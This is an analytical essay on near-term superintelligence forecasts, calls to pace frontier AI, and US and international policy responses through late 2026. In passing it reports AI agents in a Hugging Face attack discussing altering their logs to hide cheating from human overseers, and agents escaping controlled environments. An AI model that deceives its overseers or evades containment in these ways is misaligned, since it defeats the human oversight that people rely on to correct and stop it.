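Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, by at most about a year and a half each time, and then earlier when new evidence came in. The April 2026 update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" He would have kept 2027 if he were defending a fixed belief, and would not have announced a delay if he only wanted to alarm people.

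A forecaster's median should move later when a year passes without superintelligence, even if she learns nothing else. The hypothetical forecaster from the background section gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and had a median of 2035. If it has not arrived by the end of 2027, her other probabilities grow in proportion and her median becomes 2038. If it has not arrived by the end of 2028 either, her median becomes 2042. Both changes follow from her original probabilities, though a newspaper could report them as embarrassing delays.

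Revisions can still reveal a mistake. thezvi, who welcomed the shorter timelines of November 2026, complains that many people were only correcting their failure to react months earlier, when the companies had already described how fast they were moving. He adds that what matters is what happens next, not past predictive failures. That is reasonable for someone who can assess the evidence directly, but a legislator who cannot has little to go on besides the forecaster's record.

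### Whether the delay cost anyone credibility

Some of the coverage in January 2026 was mocking. Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) told Hungarian readers that AI was not developing fast enough and the end of the world would have to be postponed. In Croatia, the headline of Bug's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* falsely claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the destruction of humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind. In the scenario, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s, and only in one of the two endings, as Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* correctly reported in Romania.

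Other outlets were more neutral. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, at least kept the word "possible". Antena 3 reported that 2027 had been only the most likely year and that some of the authors had expected later dates. It quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who said many other people had pushed back their estimates over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. Much of this coverage repeats a single Guardian article, so the number of headlines is a poor guide to how many journalists had lost patience.

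The best evidence of damage comes from Washington. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had read the scenario, according to Rodriguez. After Kokotajlo's announcement in November 2025, Marcus reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and felt he had been misled. If that is right, Krishnan had a reason to discount the next warning. But Marcus had been attacking the scenario since it came out, and he does not show that Krishnan ever trusted it or changed any decision because of the delay.

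Events since then suggest that the damage was limited. Hinton could still warn members of Congress in September 2026 that they had about a year, and Christiano's lectures in November made news in several countries. Their audiences may have listened because of the Hugging Face attack and the METR report, and might have listened sooner if nobody had mentioned 2027. Nobody appears to have measured this, but a researcher could tell half of a group of readers about the delayed forecast, show all of them a new warning, and ask how much they believed it.

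The postponement that newspapers reported was a change of forecast, not a missed date. As of early December 2026, the first of the four milestones in AI 2027, a superhuman coder in March 2027, is still three months away. Kokotajlo's latest estimates make it more likely than not that this date will be missed.

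## What advocates ask for when they think the date is near

Advocates who expect superintelligence next year have to rely on what already exists, mainly companies that can stop a training run and officials who can order them to. If they expected it in thirty years, they could ask for remedies that take decades, such as training a generation of safety researchers or negotiating a treaty that provides for inspections. A five-year doctorate on alignment started now would finish two years after the end of the three-year period that worries Christiano.

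In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. In September 2026 he still wanted laws, but he asked AI companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

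A near date can also be a reason to build institutions sooner. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion would leave no time for long deliberation or trial and error, so people have to prepare before it starts.

How much delay someone asks for depends on a second estimate as well as the date:

delay needed = time needed to make superintelligence safe − time until superintelligence arrives

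Someone who expects superintelligence later may still ask for a longer delay, because the delay needed also depends on how long they think the safety work will take. Suppose one person expects superintelligence in two years and thinks the safety work will take three. She needs a delay of one year. Another expects superintelligence in nine years but thinks the work will take 15, so he needs a delay of six.

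### Asking for a slowdown

In the second half of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies made four widely reported appeals. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a thread on X. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes much of it. On 12 September Amodei (2026) published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a warning that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length.

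| Statement | Date | Confidence | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None, but companies "could be close" to automating AI research | A "real risk" of losing control of progress | Tools for slowing down later |
| Coxon | End of the decade | AI "could" kill everyone | Coordination, perhaps a temporary ban on improving models |
| Amodei | 6–12 months until AI agents could take over the internet | A "worry", with no probability | Slower progress, checked by outsiders |
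| Wang | "The next year" for important choices | Superintelligence "is arriving" | "Meaningfully different actions", unspecified |

None of the four gives a probability, and only Coxon's date is for human extinction.

#### The employees' letter

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had.

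The letter contains no date, so people with very different expectations could sign it. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it was negligent not to plan for one. A third OpenAI employee, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban.

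Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was far too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, officials would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger but defended the wording, because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter.

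By the evening of publication, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter, according to a tally that used headcounts from LinkedIn. These figures are weak evidence of what other employees thought, since many had probably not yet been asked to sign. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. In its endorsement, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

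OpenAI also signed an appeal by 235 companies, dated four days before the employees' letter, that urged the government not to restrict models whose weights anyone can download (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The two letters' positions are compatible while open models are fairly weak. But if companies released the weights of the most capable models, nobody could recall them, and the tools the employees wanted would be much less useful.

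#### Coxon's resignation

Coxon wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He was reporting what his colleagues consider possible, and did not estimate how likely it was. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports him as saying that AI could kill everyone "in a decade", which moves the deadline from 2030 to 2036.

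Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied publicly that Coxon was correct. The two agree about the danger, but Hubinger's estimate does not confirm Coxon's date. He puts the risk of extinction at more than 10% within a decade, a longer period than Coxon's. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance of extinction by the end of 2030.

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but he thought preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

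#### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei thinks that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause. In his view, models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. If a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, he writes, their alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

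His short deadline is for something less than superintelligence. After the attack on Hugging Face, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a different use for extra time when he told a podcast in July that companies might have to pace development so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fixing vulnerable software might take less time than learning to align a superintelligence.

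At the end of November, Amodei (2026) gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Meanwhile, Anthropic would try a voluntary wait of 14 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of the longer wait. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic had also delayed a large training run by six weeks,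 but in the model this gains only two or three days because other research continues.

Even five months is less than half the shorter delay Amodei hoped for in September. But his proposed law has other parts, and it would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. The estimates are also very uncertain.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) does a simpler calculation. If six generations of models separate today's AI from one that Anthropic could no longer stop, and no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each generation, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. This is generous to Anthropic, because its staff could continue research with the previous model during each wait. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Many people who want a slowdown reject this,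 because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one.

Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would resume it, as slowly as possible, only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. As recently as August his dates were years later than Anthropic's, so an earlier date cannot explain why he asks for more than Anthropic does. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slowdown, while Amodei hopes a year or two would achieve much of that reduction.

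#### Wang's post and the "point of no return"

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Wang had warned of "a technological point of no return", but the phrase does not appear in the long passages that other outlets quote. Wang wrote that "how humanity acts over the next year will have great consequence" for the future. Separately, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, or over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He did not say that either would exist within a year, or that it would be too late to act after that.

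The day before, an Anthropic mathematician had claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Wang reasoned that AI should soon be able to automate AI research because it is "much less intellectually demanding" than such a proof (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). But *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that mathematicians were still checking the proof. Wang also said the remaining obstacles were specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and experiments could slow a feedback loop even if brilliant AI researchers ran it.

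He asked the industry to depart from its "default path" without saying how. In a second post he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that its chief executive wanted companies to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on self-improving AI. Meta still aims at "delivering superintelligence to everyone", according to its *The Future is for Everyone*. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China.

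Politicians went much further than Wang had. Within hours, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wrote that action "can't wait until 2027", and she and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### Calling for a halt without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want the world to stop trying to build superintelligence, but they refuse to say when it would arrive. The book's website separates "easy calls" from "hard calls". They consider it an easy call that AI much smarter than people would be lethal, but a hard call to predict the year it would arrive. Similarly, someone watching a grandmaster play chess against a beginner can be sure who will win without knowing on which move.

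The analogy works only if the outcome is that clear, and by Soares's own account, many experts put the chance of catastrophe at 20% or lower. For someone who puts it at 90%, the case for a halt is about as strong whether superintelligence is due in 2028 or 2045. But someone who puts it at 5% might accept a short pause and reject a long one, and would want to know how much time remains. Leaving out the date therefore makes the argument depend more heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which is disputed just as much as the date.

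Leaving out the year lets people who disagree about METR's trend join the same campaign, and a missed date can't discredit it. But an undated warning lacks urgency. Yudkowsky and Soares try to add urgency by saying that humanity should react soon because nobody knows how much more warning it will get, but officials could have heard the same advice in any earlier year.

Three campaigning organisations have each found a different substitute for a date.

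| Campaign | What it wants to stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Development of superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, and the public strongly supports it |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general models | Developers can build them safely and under democratic control |
| ControlAI | Development of superintelligence | Twenty years have passed |

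In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Six months later, no major company had stopped. The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence sets conditions instead of a fixed period, so its demand cannot expire in the same way. Its only mention of timing is that companies hope to build superintelligence in the coming decade.

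ControlAI, which mainly lobbies legislators, proposed a twenty-year halt to superintelligence development in its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*. The halt is meant to give governments time to build institutions that could oversee superintelligence, so its length is based on how long that would take rather than on when the danger arrives. PauseAI, which organises protests, wants governments to agree to its proposed pause by treaty.

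If superintelligence is thirty years away, a ban that covers only superintelligence would impose very little burden for most of that time, because nobody could build it anyway. A pause on training large models would impose a burden from the first day. The narrower ban is therefore easier to defend to people who expect late dates, but it is harder to enforce, because developers cannot tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. A government that seriously tried to enforce the ban would probably have to limit large training runs as well, which is much of what PauseAI asks for.

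### The same date as an argument for racing

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence to follow soon after. He wanted AI companies to protect their models from Chinese spies and build their data centres in the United States or allied countries, and he expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

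Amodei made a more limited case in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that AI would be smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. He argued that if the United States kept those chips from China, it and its allies might gain a lasting lead, because their AI would help them build better AI.

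These arguments also assume that a rival will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, and that whoever builds it first will gain power that others cannot challenge. On those assumptions, a near date makes slowing down look more dangerous, because a country can make up for a lost year if superintelligence is twenty years away, but perhaps not if it is two years away.

The case for racing also assumes that the winner would control what it had built. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference which country loses control first. Aschenbrenner took this problem seriously and used it as an argument for speed. He argued that a country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could spend six months on safety without being overtaken.

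Aschenbrenner's argument works if the delay needed for safety is shorter than the American lead over China. Lifland rejects it because he thinks the safety work needs many years and the lead is "nowhere near that long". Amodei still says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and still wants to restrict China's chips, but he now argues, as Aschenbrenner did, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he finds Anthropic's precautions inadequate.

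Wang has moved in the same direction. In January 2025, when he ran the data company Scale AI, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that America must win "the AI war". Two months later he, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke rivals to sabotage it.

Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Beijing has some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States withholds its chips. Coxon, describing the companies from the inside, said that what sometimes felt like "excessive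 paranoia" about China helped people justify pushing ahead.

### What near dates do to an audience

No published experiment appears to have varied the predicted date of superintelligence and measured whether a nearer date increases support for restricting AI. In a related study of automation, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Anil Menon told randomly chosen groups of American adults that AI would transform work by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The nearer dates did little to change support for remedies such as retraining and a basic income. This is only weak evidence about superintelligence, because people may react differently to a warning about their lives than to one about their jobs.

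A researcher could test the question directly by giving one group a warning dated 2028 and another the same warning dated 2045, then asking both whether the government should halt large training runs. With about 1,600 people in each group, the study would have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in support.

Other experiments have tested alarming messages without varying the date. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In a 2015 review of research on frightening messages, most of them about health, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found a modest average effect. The typical person who received such a message was more persuaded than about 61% of those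 who did not. Messages worked better when they described what people could do, and when they recommended a one-time action. This suggests that a date so close that nothing seems to help could weaken a campaign, though a frightened audience may respond well to a one-time request such as signing a petition.

The effects on individuals are better documented, though only as anecdotes. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, introducing Christiano's lectures, begged listeners to "get off the sidelines while there is still some time to act" and, if possible, to work on the problem full-time. Forbes reported in 2025 that some students had left Harvard and MIT because they feared AGI or wanted to work on its risks before it arrived. That September, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In November 2026, campaigners held a March Against AI Extinction in London, the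 day before Wang's post.

Some people respond by no longer planning for the long term. Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he was not saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around, but he has kept campaigning. Nobody seems to have counted the people who heard the same warnings and decided that acting was pointless, and they would be much harder to find than people who march.

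### Who gains from urgency

Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some readers called it a marketing ploy. Quartz had said that his January warning read like "a positioning statement", and Marcus had complained that *AI 2027* helped AI companies attract investors. A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Alberto, who takes Amodei's worries at face value, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier.

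Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. His question also counts against the charge that AI companies ask for regulation out of self-interest, since greed is a poor explanation for requesting rules that would ruin them. The charge makes more sense if the companies expect rules they can easily survive.

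Anthropic's steps so far do not settle whether its concern is sincere. A 14-day wait is a small sacrifice compared with a danger that Amodei says could be catastrophic. A company might offer only that much because it sincerely feared being overtaken by careless rivals, or because it wanted to look careful without losing sales. Accepting the 60-to-90-day wait before its rivals did would be much better evidence of sincerity.

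Coxon took a bigger risk than the employees who signed the July letter, at least those at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose employers supported it. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if governments adopted the ban he thought might be necessary. His choice is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but not that 2030 is the right date. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

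People who argue for speed also have interests. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on its predictions, so he can profit if the race he described goes ahead. Nvidia's chief executive dismissed Hinton's estimate as unscientific, and the company sells chips that would be less valuable if training were limited. It also signed the letter Willison describes against restricting open models.

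## How governments have responded to near dates

Between 2025 and late 2026, company leaders and researchers gave near dates to the US Congress, the White House and the leaders of the European Union. Many officials made strong statements in response but took much weaker measures. Some of those measures had little to do with the dates.

### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters, led in the Senate by Ted Cruz, argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Amodei replied in the New York Times in June, in *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook*, that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for such a ban and could fundamentally change the world within two years.

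Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill and later said she had not known the ban was in it, made a similar argument without a forecast. She wrote that people had "no idea what AI will be capable of" over the next ten years. This objection does not depend on a near date. The invented forecaster from the background section, whose median is 2035, would give nearly even odds of superintelligence before a ten-year ban ended in mid-2035, but someone who put the chance at one in ten could still object to restricting the states for so long.

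On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise on a five-year ban had just collapsed and Cruz himself then voted for removal. Some objections to the ban were also unrelated to how fast AI was advancing. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated the compromise and then abandoned it, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and musicians' voices. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the federal government overriding their states.

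In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too onerous. The order could not repeal those laws, and states continued to regulate AI. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up implementation of a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

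### Congress in September 2026

When Hinton told members of Congress in September 2026 that they had "maybe a year", he meant the time left to act, but a listener could easily have taken it as a forecast that people would lose control of AI in 2027. Two months later he said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than them within ten years, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). The two statements are compatible if legislation takes several years to work. At the pace of the EU's AI Act, legislators who want to prevent something six and a quarter years away have one year left to propose a law.

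Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, WLRN reports. Amodei had published his essay the day before, so Johnson was probably responding to the company leaders and not to Hinton. There is a reasonable case for his caution, because a law written in a few weeks could miss something as important as the general-purpose models that the first draft of the EU's AI Act left out. But the House's timetable depended more on the elections than on careful drafting. The House had one more week of business before a break of more than six weeks, about an eighth of Hinton's year, that lasted until after the midterms on 3 November.

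Ten members of Congress from both parties asked the House leadership that month to fast-track the AI bills already before the House. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped from controlled environments.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching bill came from Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

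The ban's effect depends heavily on how the law defines superintelligence, and the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, described the definition in two ways. The middle column of the table gives the version from their short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The right-hand column gives the version from their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

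| | Early summary | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with people | Matches or exceeds it | Exceeds it |
| Where | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach this level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

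The early version would cover AGI as well as superintelligence. Some researchers think AGI exists, and they might conclude that companies have already built what the bill bans. The later version is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, though an AI could exceed the average person in most domains and still fall well short of the best experts. Both versions may simplify the same legal text. Either way, a court would have to decide what "most domains" means, which supports Johnson's point about taking time over the wording.

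The bill would also ban systems with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. In the September release, Casar added the ability to develop new AI in place of humans. This part of the bill is close to Barnett's deadline, which is the first model able to automate AI research.

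Existing systems may already have some of these characteristics. According to Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, Christiano described how the agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed altering their activity logs to hide the cheating from their human overseers. If that counts as a capacity to deceive humans, the ban would cover models that companies have already built, and perhaps most capable chatbots.

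#### The pause

The pause would last until the new department was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. Most laws take effect only once officials have written the detailed rules. This bill would stop development before then, which is sensible for anyone who believes the date is near, because the main delay would be the time Congress needs to pass it.

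The sponsors' summary gives no length for the pause. The US government opened the Department of Homeland Security a little over three months after its 2002 founding law, but largely by combining existing agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had more to build from scratch, opened a year after its 2010 founding law. Writing and defending new rules usually takes another year or more. Those precedents suggest the pause would probably last at least a year or two, about as long as the extra time Amodei hoped for in September.

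A pause on "advanced" AI also needs a definition of "advanced", and governments often use training compute. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which GPT-4 probably exceeded in 2023. A pause at that level would affect every leading developer and many smaller ones. It would also become less effective over time unless officials lowered the limit, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable model. Even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a threefold improvement each year, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need about a ninth as many in two years.

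#### Penalties and support

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. An ordinary fine might not deter a company that expects superintelligence to make it the most powerful firm in the world. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built, although nobody could be sure that every copy was destroyed.

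Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

Others oppose a mandatory American pause unless China accepts one too. The bill would make it US policy to seek an international ban and to use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence, but its domestic pause would take effect with or without an agreement. Sanders compared reaching an agreement to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, but both countries kept most of their weapons during those talks. A country that pauses AI development first takes a bigger risk, unless its lead is long enough to outlast the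 negotiations.

### Bills that depend on a trigger

Two bills from July do not address when superintelligence will arrive. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four others, would require AI developers to undergo audits and assessments according to their revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to examine how companies manage risks. If a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development work.

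The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, including by cutting off users.

People can support either bill whether they expect superintelligence in 2028 or 2050, which probably helped both bills attract sponsors from each party. Neither bill does much harm if the danger is distant, because an unused suspension power imposes little burden apart from the audits. The sponsors also won't have to defend a predicted date if nothing happens next year.

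A suspension can work only if someone recognises the danger in time. The commerce secretary would need evidence of a risk that is both catastrophic and imminent, and the company that has the evidence would lose money from a suspension. Even the company may not know of the risk until it has trained the model. If AI progress becomes as fast as Christiano fears, a six-month inquiry might finish after the point of no return. The audits could give officials information earlier, especially if auditors can see models that companies use only internally.

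A working shutdown system would give governments more time, because they could use it within days. But companies would have to build it beforehand and test it against a model that might resist, and it would not shut down copies that thieves or users were running on their own machines. Such a system could have helped in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own systems.

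Other proposals were narrower still. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to discover and control AI agents. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz were revising a 2023 bill. WLRN, citing Politico, reported that drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms their models cause.

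None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Members elected in the November midterms take their seats in January, so the elections could not change this year's votes. Bills that the present Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The same president will be able to veto bills passed by the new Congress, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

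### The White House

Trump had heard the near dates too, at least through company leaders' public statements. After Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and did not offer a later date.

Trump seems to take superintelligence seriously as a prize. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". He said that whoever won superintelligence would win, that the United States was far ahead of China, and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A near date would probably strengthen this view, because he sees superintelligence as a race to win and does not believe there is a danger of AI takeover. Sanders thinks Trump is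 mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy.

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary measures. In June the president signed an order creating a process through which developers can share frontier models with the government before releasing them to the public. The process does not obviously cover a model that a company never releases, and an intelligence explosion may begin with such a model.

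On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Like the FRONTIER Act, it uses outside auditors, but unlike the Act, it includes no power to suspend a company's work. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) reports that in October Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

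The accord is a change from two weeks earlier, when Trump was dismissing calls for regulation. It could also protect the companies from stricter rules, since legislators may be reluctant to act while the industry can point to a new agreement. Before the signing, Casar objected that no other industry works through voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

#### The dialogue with China

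AI safety was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited Washington in the last week of September. Sanders wanted the two presidents to agree to ban superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

The United States and China agreed to less than either request. On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement referred simply to an AI dialogue.

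An incident channel could still be valuable. If agents from one country attacked systems in the other, officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel could start working within days but would not limit what either country builds. A verification regime like Barnett's would need inspectors in both countries' data centres, and the talks had not reached that stage.

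### The UN Security Council

On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech to the General Assembly, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*, 2026). Amodei had published his essay eleven days earlier, so the members could have known how little time he thought was left.

The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, which gives it more legal power than the other bodies that heard these warnings. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, can each veto a resolution. Trump had just rejected global control of AI, so the Council was very unlikely to limit training, whatever date the two men gave it. It could have taken a smaller step, such as asking member states to report serious incidents.

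### The Dublin summit

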